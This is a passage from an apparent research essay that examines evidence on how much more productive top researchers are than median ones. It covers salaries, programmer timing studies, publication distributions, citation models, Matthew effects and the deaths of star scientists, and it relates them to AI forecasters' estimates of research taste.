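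Things besides skill raise the top offers. Companies that believe they are in a race for an enormous prize will pay a lot for a small improvement in their chances, which may explain the $100 million packages that Meta reportedly offered to researchers at OpenAI. A researcher who changes employer also brings knowledge of expensive experiments that the new employer has not run. And many of the best-paid people manage teams, so their pay partly reflects how much they improve other people's work.

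Pay can also understate differences. The physicist William Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, found that researchers had to publish 30 to 50% more to win a 10% raise. At that rate, someone with 6.25 times a colleague's output would have earned only 1.5 to 1.9 times as much. Researchers' abilities are unlikely to have spread out as much since then as their salaries have. The recent offers are decent evidence that AI companies think they can identify the best people and cannot replace them with larger numbers of ordinary ones, but they provide very little evidence about whether the best are twice as good as the median or ten times.

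### Programmers on the same task

Timing people on the same task gives a ratio that doesn't depend on the market. The most famous such ratio comes from *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968), which tested whether programmers find errors faster at a terminal connected to the computer than when they hand in a job and wait for the printout. They did, but the differences between people attracted far more attention. On one problem, the slowest of 12 experienced programmers spent 170 hours debugging and the fastest spent 6, a ratio of 28 to 1.

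That ratio reflects the programmers' circumstances as well as their skill. Some worked at terminals and others did not. Only eight of the 12 already knew the high-level language available to them, and some wrote in machine language. One group had 4.6 times as much experience with shared computers as the other. In *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"* (1967), the computer scientist Butler Lampson had already criticised an earlier paper on the work for failing to consider what its numbers meant.

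Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, corrected the ratio between the slowest and fastest people's working times from 28:1 to 14:1. He also objected to comparing these two extremes at all, and used working times from many other experiments to compare the slowest and fastest quarters instead. The typical member of the slowest quarter usually took two to three times as long as the typical member of the fastest quarter, and rarely more than four times as long. He added that real workplaces may be more varied than these experiments, in which many of the subjects were students.

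A simple calculation illustrates his objection to extremes. Suppose working times are lognormal and the slow quarter takes three times as long as the fast one. The slowest of 12 such people will typically take about 5 times as long as the fastest. Among 1,000 people from the same population, the ratio will be about 22.

Prechelt's ratios are much smaller than the survey's 6.25, but they compare much less extreme people. The middle of the fastest quarter is only 1.15 SDs from the median, whereas the best of 1,000 is 3.09 SDs away. If we extend the same lognormal curve that far, a ratio of 2 between the quarters implies that the best of 1,000 is about 2.5 times as fast as the median. Ratios of 3 and 4 imply 4.4 and 6.4 times as fast. A critic can therefore think that most programmers differ by a factor of two or three without rejecting the forecasters' numbers. The extension tends to overstate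 how fast the best are, though, because working times usually have their long tail on the slow side. A person who gets stuck can take almost any amount of time, but the time needed to type the program limits how fast anyone can finish.

*Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones, but it misreads the percentiles behind that figure. The data come from a later experiment by Prechelt, in which programmers solved one problem in seven languages. Among those who used Java, times ranged from 3.8 to 63 hours, a ratio of 17. The 75th percentile was 18.5 hours and the 25th was 7.25, a ratio of about 2.55, and the ratio of the 90th percentile to the median was 3.7. Because these are percentiles of hours, the programmer at the 90th percentile is slow. The 3.7 therefore measures how far a poor programmer falls behind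 the median, and a good programmer's lead over the median could be quite different.

Even a perfect version of this experiment would cover only part of research. The experimenter chooses the problem and decides what counts as a solution, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a programmer judges which program to write, which is part of taste in AI research.

### Papers, factors and heavy tails

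Scientists do choose their own problems, and their output varies far more than the programmers' times. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted papers by chemists and physicists and found a simple pattern. Klebanov and Kuvaeva (2023), in *Heavy-tailed probability distributions in social sciences*, give it as

*n*(*x*) = *n*<sub>1</sub> / *x*<sup>*a*</sup>,

where *n*(*x*) is the number of scientists with *x* papers, *n*<sub>1</sub> is the number with one, and *a* is often about 2. For every 100 scientists with one paper, there are then 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

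Under Lotka's law, about 61% of scientists have a single paper, so the median scientist has one. The top scientist's number depends almost entirely on how many scientists we count. The most prolific of 1,000 would have about 600 papers, and the most prolific of a million would have about 600,000, which is impossible. For the 6,891 chemists in Lotka's own data, the law predicts that the most prolific would have about 4,200 papers over ten years, but the actual number was 346. A ratio of 346 to 1 is still enormous, but part of it comes from taking the median over everyone who has published, since many people who publish once are students who then leave research.

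Ratios are much smaller among people who stay in the profession, and they vary between groups. *One look at the rating of scientific publications and corresponding toy-model* (Klebanov, 2017) lists publication counts from ResearchGate for mathematicians at Charles University in Prague. In the department of probability and statistics, the most prolific of 22 people had 278 publications and the median was 22, a ratio of almost 13. The top four accounted for two thirds of the total. In the department of mathematical analysis, the most prolific of 17 people had 83 and the median was 28, a ratio of about 3. These are career totals, so older members have an advantage. Still, if two departments of one university can differ this much, a ratio from one AI company may not apply to another.

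Shockley had a theory of why output varies so much. Some people in the laboratories he studied published at least 50 times as fast as others, and the logarithms of their publication rates roughly followed a normal curve. He suggested that publishing a paper requires eight things:

1. thinking of a good problem
2. being able to work on it
3. recognising a worthwhile result
4. knowing when to stop and write it up
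5. writing adequately
6. learning from criticism
7. having the determination to submit the paper
8. persisting with the changes a journal asks for

If output is the product of all eight factors, someone who is 50% better at each will publish about 26 times as much (1.5<sup>8</sup>), even though no single advantage is remarkable. But someone who cannot recognise a worthwhile result will publish almost nothing, even if they are excellent at the other seven.

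Under Shockley's model, the survey's 6.25 seems quite ordinary, since it takes only a 26% advantage in each of the eight factors. Suppose that 26% is one SD in each factor and that the factors vary independently. Someone one SD above the median in all eight is then about 2.8 SDs above it in the logarithm of output, a level that roughly one person in 430 should reach. A large AI company would have a few such people. If instead people who are good at one thing tend to be good at the others, the same spread in each factor produces a wider spread in output. The model also makes the lognormal distribution a natural guess, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a normal distribution.

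But his eight factors are what it takes to produce papers, rather than to make discoveries. The last two mainly concern dealing with journals, which a researcher at a secretive AI company may never need to do. Nobody has measured whether AI research has eight such factors or three.

For decades, psychologists who studied work mostly assumed that performance follows a normal curve. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) challenged this with 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. A Pareto distribution fitted better than a normal one in 94% of the samples. If this holds for researchers, a few people account for a large share of the output, and the typical researcher's output is a poor guide to the total.

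However, they compared the Pareto distribution only with the normal, so Pareto could have fit better even if the population was lognormal. Their choice of measure also favored Pareto. For researchers, they counted papers in the leading journals of each field, which left out anyone with no such paper, and most of those included had only one or two. A normal curve cannot fit counts like these, even if the researchers' abilities are normally distributed.

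*On the Distribution of Job Performance* (Beck, Beatty and Sackett, 2014) argues that performance looks much closer to a normal distribution when the measure covers the whole range of workers and of their work, and when everyone has similar opportunities. Counts of rare achievements are almost bound to be skewed, because most people have few or none.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose researchers' abilities follow a normal curve, the quality of each person's papers varies around their ability by one SD, and a journal accepts only papers at least two SDs above the median researcher's level. The median researcher gets 2.3% of papers accepted, someone one SD higher gets 16%, and someone two SDs higher gets 50%. Someone three SDs higher, the best of about 1,000 researchers, gets 84% accepted and so has 37 times as many papers in the journal as the median researcher,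 even though ability has no heavy tail.

This does not establish that forecasters should use the normal curve, because the right distribution depends partly on which research output matters. If AI progress depends mainly on rare, excellent ideas, then counting only those is the right measure, and the skew it shows is real. If progress depends on the steady accumulation of modest improvements, the broader measures that Beck and colleagues recommended are closer to the truth.

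Aguinis later moved to a less extreme position. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (2017), he, Joo and Bradley compared how well several distributions fit 229 samples from many occupations. Distributions with exponential tails fit best in about 75% of the samples. These include Pareto-like distributions with a cut-off, which start out like Lotka's law but fall faster at the top. The most productive people were still far ahead of the median, but not as far as a pure Pareto curve would put them. Lotka's most prolific chemist, with 346 papers instead of 4,200, fits this pattern.

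### The best of a thousand and the best of a million

The shape of the tail matters a great deal beyond a single company, though it hardly matters for describing one. Suppose the best of 1,000 researchers is worth 6.25 medians, as in the survey. We can draw three curves through that point and the median. With an exponential tail, every tenfold gain in rank adds about 1.9 medians. With a lognormal, every additional standard deviation multiplies value by about 1.8. With a Pareto, every tenfold gain in rank multiplies value by nearly 2.

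| Best of | Exponential tail | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 9.1 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 17 | 48 |

All entries are multiples of one median researcher. For the best of 10 or 100 researchers, the curves are close enough that someone using a noisy survey could easily mistake one for another. The best of a million equals 12, 17 or 48 median researchers, depending on the curve. The Pareto curve starts lowest and ends highest, so a company whose 90th-percentile researcher is barely better than the median may have the most exceptional researchers at the very top.

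The gap grows with the number of researchers on every curve, which makes the survey's 6.25 hard to interpret. Kokotajlo and Lifland's respondents came from two companies and weren't told how many colleagues to compare. Given their answer of 6.25, the lognormal curve puts the best of a million researchers at 25 times the median if they were thinking of the best of 300 people, but at only 13 times if they were thinking of the best of 3,000.

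Hiring also changes the gap. If a company employs the best 10,000 people in a field of a million, its median employee is better than all but one in 200 people in the field, and its top researcher is the best of the million. On the lognormal curve, that top researcher is worth only 3.6 times as much as the company's median employee. If the company had hired 10,000 people at random, the ratio would be 9.1. On the Pareto curve, the ratio is about 12 either way, because the top slice of a Pareto distribution has the same shape as the whole.

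AI companies choose their staff carefully, so a sixfold gap among their researchers would be surprising if skill in the wider field had only a modest lognormal spread. Either the field's spread is much wider, its tail is heavier, or the companies' hiring doesn't select very well for the skills that matter later. The last possibility deserves more attention, because interviewers can test programming in an afternoon but may need years to find out whether someone picks good research directions.

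The choice of comparison group can affect the estimated gap more than any of the surveys. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that the median researcher at a leading AI company has at least 3 times the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly 10 times. Their survey figure puts a top researcher at 3.25 times the company median, so the same researcher would be at about 10 to 33 times the worldwide median.

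Their expectations about even larger populations do not fit the lognormal distribution they used to calculate [the time from SAR to SIAR](#what-it-means-to-double-a-gap-in-skill). They speculated that among 1,000 or a million Earths, someone would have perhaps 10 times the research taste of the best people alive. Suppose that today's best person is one in a million and that the best of 1,000 people has 3.25 times the median's taste. If taste follows a Pareto distribution, the best person from 1,000 Earths would have 3.7 times the taste of today's best, and the best from a million Earths would have 14 times, so a guess of 10 is reasonable. If taste follows a lognormal distribution, the figures are only 1.6 and 2.4, and finding someone with 10 times the taste would take about 500 billion billion Earths.

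## How much of the difference is skill

### Equal researchers, unequal records

Suppose 1,000 researchers have exactly the same ability and each starts with one paper. A researcher's chance of publishing another is proportional to the number already published, because papers bring grants, students and invitations to collaborate. By the time the average researcher has ten papers, the median researcher has seven and the most prolific has about 70. If everyone instead had the same constant chance of publishing, the median researcher would have ten and the most prolific would have about 21.

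The first group has a tenfold gap between top and median, wider than the 6.25-fold gap in Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey, even though everyone in it is equally skilled. Whoever is ahead halfway through will probably still be ahead at the end, so even a stable lead could come from early luck. Skewed paper counts, like those behind Lotka's law, are therefore compatible with large differences in skill, small ones or none.

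### A personal factor times luck

We can learn more from the order of successes within each career. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) analysed 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers and no gap longer than five years. It measured each paper's impact by its citations in the first ten years.

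Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of papers they published. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists published their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers. But when the researchers shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers, the timing of the most-cited papers followed the same overall pattern. The pattern came from how many papers people published at each stage of their careers. The researchers found the same random order in six other disciplines.

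This suggests that scientists don't get steadily better or worse at producing hits. It does not mean that they are all equally good at it. If every paper were a ticket in the same lottery, people with equally many papers would differ only by chance, yet some physicists had high citation counts on paper after paper. The researchers therefore gave each person a constant factor:

*c* = *Q* × *p*,

where *c* is the number of citations a paper gets, *Q* belongs to the scientist and *p* is the luck of that particular paper. Everyone draws *p* from the same distribution. To estimate *Q* for someone with many papers:

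1. Take the logarithm of each paper's citation count.
2. Average these logarithms over the scientist's papers.
3. Subtract the average logarithm of luck, which was 0.92 for the physicists.
4. Undo the logarithm.

Three papers with 5, 20 and 50 citations would give a *Q* of about 6.8, though a serious estimate needs many more papers. Because *Q* is based on the average logarithm of citation counts, a single success has little effect on it. If one of a scientist's 20 papers had received 100 times as many citations, *Q* would be only 26% higher.

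Three physicists with about 100 papers each had *Q* values of roughly 10, 3.3 and 1.5. *Q* was also stable. For 95% of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, it differed between the first and second halves of their careers by no more than chance would produce.

Whether luck or *Q* matters more depends on how many papers we look at. The logarithm of luck had a variance of 0.93 and the logarithm of *Q* a variance of 0.21, so luck explains about 82% of the variation between single papers. Luck averages out across papers, so if we compare scientists' average log citations over 20 papers each, *Q* explains 82% of the variation and luck 18%.

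We can also use the same variance to estimate how far apart people are. Each SD of *Q* multiplies citations by about 1.58, so the best of 1,000 such physicists would have about 4.1 times the *Q* of the median one. This is very close to the AI forecasters' estimate of 4 for research taste, but probably by coincidence, since their estimate is of value per experiment in AI companies, not citations in physics.

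*Q* is also a poor measure of taste, or skill at choosing problems. Someone who regularly picks better problems will get more citations on average, and the four steps above will attribute that to *Q*, even though the model assumes that all scientists pick their projects from the same pool. But the steps will also attribute to *Q* the advantage of a famous laboratory, a large field or a well-connected supervisor, as long as it lasts for the whole career. Sinatra and colleagues checked several possible explanations for the differences in *Q* and found no simple one.

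Random timing does not hold for every measure of success either. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak disruption in scientific careers* (2025) scored papers by how far they displace the work they build on. Computer scientists and physicists published their most disruptive paper earlier than they would have if the order of their papers were random. A factor that stays constant for citations may therefore miss abilities or habits that change with age.

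*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the model to 1.2 million scientists, as well as to musicians, authors and film-makers. Across scientific fields, the share of the variation between single papers explained by luck ranged from 51.7% in theoretical computer science to 55.5% in space science and astronomy. These shares are much lower than the physicists' 82%, probably because the physicists were selected for publishing steadily for 20 years, which makes them more alike than everyone who enters a field. AI companies select their researchers too, so luck may explain more of the variation between projects inside a company than between papers in the field as a whole.

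The share of luck, though, hardly changes from one activity to another. It was 50.7% for both classical music and hip-hop, and 54.6% for both political scientists and book authors. One would expect skill to matter to different degrees in such different kinds of work. The similarity may instead come from something they share, such as how audiences spread their attention.

### The same careers without talent

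Scientists often copy references from other papers' lists. The physicist M. V. Simkin and a colleague traced identical misprints and estimated that about 80% of citations arise this way. Simkin's *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) later modeled this habit with scientists who have no talent. They copy recent citations, and the chance that a citation is copied is proportional to the logarithm of the cited author's total citations. One citation in ten is a self-citation.

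In one typical simulation of the copying model, 1,000 scientists published 25 papers each, and a single scientist wrote three of the 25 most-cited papers. If citations fell on papers regardless of their authors, the chance of anyone doing this would be only 0.2%, but someone did so in more than half of the model's simulations. The model also roughly matched the spread of luck and of personal averages in the data on physicists. Simkin concluded that stars can emerge without any talent. He also argued that Sinatra and colleagues had drawn the rival lottery model's curve wrongly, which made that model look worse than it was.

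Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, also questioned whether *Q* measures the quality of research. Simkin estimated from the published plots that 25 of the physicists had won a Nobel Prize, but only five of them were among the 25 with the highest *Q*. The correlation was 0.19. Because ratings of books and films barely rose with popularity, the paper suggested that *Q* may be closer to a talent for marketing.

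The link is stronger than a correlation of 0.19 suggests. A random 25 of the roughly 2,900 physicists would include about 0.2 laureates on average, so five is more than 20 times as many as expected by chance. *Q* is clearly related to the work that Nobel committees admire.

Simkin's evidence from mathematics is harder to reconcile with using citations as a measure of skill. A list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists includes only 22 of 60 winners of the Fields Medal and six of 22 winners of the Abel Prize, two of the highest honours in the subject. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, is not on it. But the list contains less than 1% of all mathematicians, so even six of 22 is far more than would be expected by chance. Citations can therefore help to find a group with many excellent researchers, but judging an individual by them can be badly wrong.

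Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025) proved in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* that no statistical method can distinguish talent from self-reinforcing success using records of success alone. Their simplest example is an urn with one black ball and one red. We draw a ball, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. If drawing a black ball stands for winning a grant, someone who has won three times out of three has four black balls out of five, and so an 80% chance of winning the next grant.

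Suppose instead that each applicant has a fixed chance of winning, unaffected by earlier wins, and that these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. An applicant who has won three out of three probably has a high chance, and the average for applicants with that record is again 80%. The two models give the same probability for every possible sequence of wins and losses, so we could not learn which one is true from any amount of data on such sequences.

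Gelastopoulos and colleagues constructed a similar twin for the *Q*-model. In the twin, all scientists start out equal, and the expected log citations of their next paper are a weighted average of the field's mean and their own record. With the physicists' variances, a scientist's own record gets half the weight after four or five papers. The twin predicts exactly the same careers as the *Q*-model.

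Scientists' better papers tend to come in streaks, whereas the *Q*-model implies a perfectly random order, so the model's simplicity is not a good reason to prefer it. To test the order, the researchers marked each paper as above or below its author's median and counted how often a career switched between the two. Real careers switched less often than any of 10,000 shuffled versions. The streaks do not establish that success leads to more success, because the researchers also found streaks in an experiment on song downloads in which nobody could see what others had chosen.

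Two kinds of evidence can separate the effect of early success from differences that were there from the start. Comparing people who had early success by chance with similar people who didn't shows how much early success helps by itself. A trait measured before the career begins gives some indication of how much people already differed.

### When success brings success

The first of these is the *Matthew effect*, in which well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for work of the same quality. They also attract money and good students, which can make their later work better. The sociologist Robert Merton (1968) named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have will receive more. He used the French Academy to show that recognition can be arbitrary. It has only 40 seats, and the person who would have taken a 41st may be as good as the members but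 lacks their prestige.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, used a cutoff of this kind to isolate luck. A Dutch programme gives early-career grants of €250,000 to the recent PhDs with the highest review scores. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff have almost the same scores, so any sharp difference in their later careers probably comes from the grant.

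Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much in other grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. They were also more likely to win a mid-career grant (26% against 10%) and to become full professors (28% against 19%). Part of the reason was that only 40% of the losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners. But among those who applied, about 44% of winners and 25% of losers succeeded.

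Bol and colleagues found that the grant improved careers without a matching increase in publications or citations. This makes it harder to infer skill from job titles or funding and, to a lesser extent, from citations.

The effect may also be weaker elsewhere. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the study across 14 programmes from six funders. Near the funding line, 20% of earlier winners and 18% of earlier losers won a later grant. Winners again applied more often, but reviewers did not consistently score them higher.

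Prizes can affect citations directly. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, studied life scientists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious American research funder. An appointment brings money as well as fame, so they looked only at papers published before it, whose quality the appointment could not have changed. They matched each of 3,636 such papers with a paper by a winner of a lesser prize. The two papers came from the same journal and year and had nearly the same number of citations up to the appointment.

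Papers from the year just before the appointment gained about 24 extra citations over the next ten years, while the control papers averaged 68 citations in total. Most older papers gained nothing detectable. The boost was larger for papers in less prestigious journals and on newer topics, where readers have less other evidence of quality and may rely more on the author's name.

A rise from 68 to 92 citations is a factor of 1.35, or about two thirds of an SD of *Q* among the physicists. One honour can therefore move a recent paper substantially up the scale, but it did little for the rest of a scientist's work, so fame alone seems unlikely to explain a tenfold gap in citations. However, Azoulay and colleagues compared distinguished scientists with other prize-winners, and found smaller boosts for those who were already eminent. The effect of fame could be much larger when a famous scientist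 is compared with an unknown one.

### Ability measured in advance

Teenagers at the International Mathematical Olympiad have no research reputation to bring them citations. They attempt six problems over two days, for a maximum of 42 points. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced participants' later careers and found that each additional point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations. Gold medallists were also 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with a PhD from one of the ten best mathematics programmes.

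If these percentages compound, a participant who scored 20 points more than another would later have, on average, about 1.7 times as many publications and 2.4 times as many citations. This is strong evidence that early ability matters, because everyone at the Olympiad is already exceptional. Two days of problems measure ability imprecisely, so the true relation is probably stronger. But the averages include people who left mathematics, so they partly reflect who chose to do research rather than how good they were at it.

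Participants from low-income countries published 34% less than people from high-income countries with the same score, and received 56% fewer citations. Since each point corresponds to 4.5% more citations, this citation gap is as large as the one between two people whose scores differ by 19 points. Ranking these mathematicians by citations would therefore make a difference in opportunity look like a very large difference in ability.

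The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, covers a broader group. Gifted children took the SAT, a college admissions test, at about age 12. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) followed 1,586 participants from the top 1% in mathematical ability for more than 25 years. Even among those with the same level of degree, participants with higher childhood scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

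These results are evidence against the common view that above some threshold, more ability makes no difference to a scientist's success, at least within the range that the tests could measure. They do not give us a unit for measuring research ability, because the researchers only counted who had at least one patent or publication. Knowing that someone has a higher chance of publishing once is little help in judging whether a top scientist's work is worth three times or 30 times the median scientist's.

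### What is left for a skill scale

Sinatra and colleagues' estimates let us roughly split the gap in citations into a part due to the number of papers and a part due to *Q*. They found that the number of papers varies even more between physicists than *Q* does, and that people with a high *Q* publish slightly more. If we combine the two and ignore luck, the most cited of 1,000 physicists has about 14 times as many citations as the median, typically from publishing 4.6 times as many papers with a *Q* 3 times as high. The number of papers partly reflects skill too, but it also depends on hours worked, the size of the research group and the custom of putting the group leader's name on every paper.

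Ranking people by *Q* instead puts the best of 1,000 at 4.1 times the median, but only part of that gap is skill, and nobody has measured how much. If skill accounted for half the variance in log *Q*, with reputation and circumstances making up the rest, the best of 1,000 by skill would be 2.7 times as good as the median. If it accounted for a quarter, the figure would be 2.0. A reasonable guess for these physicists is therefore that the most skilled of 1,000 is 2 to 4 times as good as the median. The gap in skill would probably be larger among scientists who have been through less selection.

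That range has a large effect on the SIAR. AI 2027's rule places the SIAR twice as far above a top researcher as a top researcher is above the median, on a logarithmic scale. If a top researcher is worth 4.1 medians, the SIAR is therefore worth 17 top researchers. If a top researcher is worth 2.7 medians, the SIAR is worth about 7 top researchers, and at 2.0 medians, only 4.

Citations would be a poor unit for these gaps even with luck and reputation removed. Suppose Anna writes ten papers with 20 citations each, while Ben writes one with 200 and nine with two each. Ben has slightly more citations in total, but Anna's *Q* is about six times as high. If their field advances through rare breakthroughs, Ben may well be the better researcher. We can't decide from citation counts alone whether to add them or average their logarithms, as *Q* does.

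The scientific value that a citation represents also varies by field, as Wiles's absence from the list of most-cited scientists illustrates. The problem is more basic in AI research, where companies keep much of their best work secret. A training method that no outsider has read about gets no citations, however much it improves the next model.

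## What the loss of star scientists shows about their value

If a top scientist is worth ten median ones, research somewhere should slow noticeably when that scientist is gone. Ordinary departures are poor evidence of this, because strong researchers tend to work with other strong researchers, and a star may leave a department because it is already declining. A sudden death, such as from a heart attack, avoids most of these problems because its timing doesn't depend on how well the scientist's co-authors were about to do. If their output then falls relative to that of similar researchers who didn't lose a co-author, the death is probably the cause.

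"Worth ten median researchers" can refer to three quantities:

- **Credited output** is the work that carries the scientist's name, such as papers and the citations they receive.
- **Effect on colleagues** is how much more other people produce because the scientist is there.
- **Loss to the field** is how much less the field would know without the scientist, or how much later it would know it.

A scientist who writes few papers but improves everyone else's experiments may be more valuable than one who publishes constantly on problems that five other groups are about to solve. The field would lose little without the second scientist, despite their large credited output.

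The deaths of star scientists are good evidence about their effect on colleagues but weaker evidence about the loss to the field. A scientist who dies at 57 has already published most of their work and trained most of their students, so the field loses only the rest of their career.

### Co-authors after a sudden death

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) started from 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5% of the profession, chosen for their funding, citations, patents or honours. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. The economists identified 5,267 co-authors of the 112 on medical school faculties, about 47 per star. They matched almost all of these co-authors with similar co-authors of stars who were still alive, and weighted each paper by how often other papers cite its journal.

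After a star's death, the co-authors' output fell by about 8% relative to the matched group, or 5% excluding papers written with the star. The loss grew over time and became clear only after three or four years, whereas grief would more plausibly cause an immediate drop followed by a recovery. The median co-author had also written only one paper with the star, and the last joint paper was on average nine years old.

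Azoulay and colleagues then looked at which co-authors lost most. The quarter whose research was closest to the star's lost about 17%, compared with 6% for the rest. Co-authors of the most-cited stars lost about 11% and the others about 3%, though that difference was only marginally significant. Co-authors at the star's institution did no worse than those elsewhere, and the star's connections to grant panels made no clear difference. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas, but they called the evidence circumstantial because they couldn't rule out that stars had also recommended their co-authors' work to journal editors.

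A 5% loss for each of 47 co-authors adds up to the output of about 2.5 average co-authors. The stars had published about 140 papers each and the co-authors 88, so a star's own credited output was about 1.6 times a co-author's. The stars had also been working for about eight years longer. By this rough count, the average star contributed more through other people's papers than through their own. The count overstates the effect on colleagues if several co-authors would have shared the same missing paper.

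It also can't be converted into a number of median researchers, because more than a quarter of the co-authors were on the elite list themselves, and the economists didn't study what happens when an ordinary scientist dies. They expected that effect to be smaller.

### Newcomers in the star's field

A field may lose nothing when a dead star's co-authors publish less, because other people can take over. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this with 452 elite life scientists who died while still active, about four in ten of them suddenly. For each paper that a star had led in the last five years of life, an algorithm found related papers by comparing keywords, titles and abstracts. The study treated each set as a small subfield. The biologist Ira Herskowitz, for example, had 12 of them, including one around a paper on how budding yeast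 forms spores. The study compared 3,076 of these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive.

After a star scientist died, the star's former co-authors published 21% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published about 9% more. The co-authors had written about 11% of the earlier papers, so the total rose by about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1% to 11%. These figures exclude the star's own papers, including those the star would have written later, but there is no sign that the rest of the subfield shrank.

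After a star died, the number of outsiders' papers that reached the most-cited 1% of the biomedical literature rose by 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise. Most of these outsiders came from other fields and had not been the star's rivals. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on a federal grant panel and only three had edited a journal, so few could have blocked outsiders directly. The number of outsiders' papers rose by 13% after the deaths of the more-cited stars and by about 4% after the deaths of the less-cited ones. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous figure.

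The evidence is too weak to show that stars hold science back. The newcomers' total output didn't rise, so they wrote the extra papers instead of papers in other subfields. The biggest increases came where the star's group was already slowing down, and the final years of a career may be quite unlike its best ones. Paper counts also can't show whether a discovery was missed because the star was gone. The economists thought the stars' net contribution over their whole careers was probably positive.

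The results do support the claim that a subfield can replace the work an established star would still have done, at least as measured by the number of its papers and their citations. The star's closest collaborators could still suffer a large loss.

### Students, colleagues and departments

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to dismiss Jewish and politically unwanted civil servants. Most professors were civil servants, and Germany lost 18% of its mathematics professors within two years. Göttingen lost ten of its 17, while many departments lost none. When the education minister asked the mathematician David Hilbert in 1934 how mathematics in Göttingen was doing without Jewish influence, Hilbert replied that there was really no mathematics there any more. Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) found that the dismissed mathematicians had published about twice as many papers in leading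 journals as those who stayed, and four times as many when papers are weighted by citations.

Waldinger followed 690 people who received mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938, and compared students in departments that lost professors with students elsewhere. An increase of one standard deviation in faculty quality, measured by citations, raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, compared with an average of 24%. It also raised the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points, compared with an average of 19%, and lifetime citations by 6.3, compared with an average of 11. Some of this may be due to contacts and recommendation letters rather than better training, and when a famous supervisor helps one student get a job, another student misses out on it.

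The professors who remained were much less affected than the students. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, studied physicists, chemists and mathematicians, and found no evidence that losing even very good scientists reduced the output of others in the same department. Another version of the paper, with the same title, adds that professors did depend strongly on the quality of their co-authors. The American deaths fit this pattern, since their effect depended on whether scientists worked on the same questions, not on whether they worked in the same place.

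Yet the departments suffered for decades. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared the dismissals with Allied bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 SDs, and the reduction persisted. Losing 10% of its physical capital, such as buildings, reduced output by only 0.05 SDs, and the department recovered. Losing stars did much more damage than losing other scientists, because stars attract other successful scientists.

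A department can therefore decline badly because potential recruits never come, even if everyone who stays is as productive as before. Most of this decline is not a loss to science as a whole, because the missing recruits worked elsewhere, as did many of the dismissed professors. Richard Courant, for example, founded a leading mathematics institute in New York.

### When stars arrive

*Why Stars Matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2014) found the same mechanism when departments gained a star, in this case in evolutionary biology. The people already in the department didn't become more productive overall, because those who worked on related topics produced more and those who worked on other topics produced less. The main benefit was better recruits afterward, especially at mid-ranked departments. That gives a university good reason to pay for a star, but other universities lose part of what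 it gains.

The collapse of the Soviet Union provides a test across a whole field. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after 1992, many of them to the United States. They were concentrated in certain areas of mathematics, so some American mathematicians had many new competitors and others had almost none. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that Americans in the crowded areas published less, wrote fewer highly cited papers, and were more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the decline, and there was no evidence that they greatly increased the total.

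The Soviet mathematicians were very valuable as measured by the output credited to them, but they seem to have added hardly anything to total output. The obvious reason is that universities had a limited number of jobs. If jobs and journal pages limit the number of papers, better mathematicians could still improve the theorems in them, and a count of papers would miss much of that improvement.

Evidence from biotechnology is more favourable to the value of stars. Zucker and Darby (1996), in *Star Scientists and Institutional Transformation*, defined stars by their discoveries of genetic sequences, and found that biotechnology firms tended to appear where and when stars were publishing. For an average firm, five papers co-written by its scientists and an academic star were associated with about five more products in development, 3.5 more on the market and 860 more employees. Promising firms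 can attract stars more easily, so some of this association would exist even if the stars contributed nothing.

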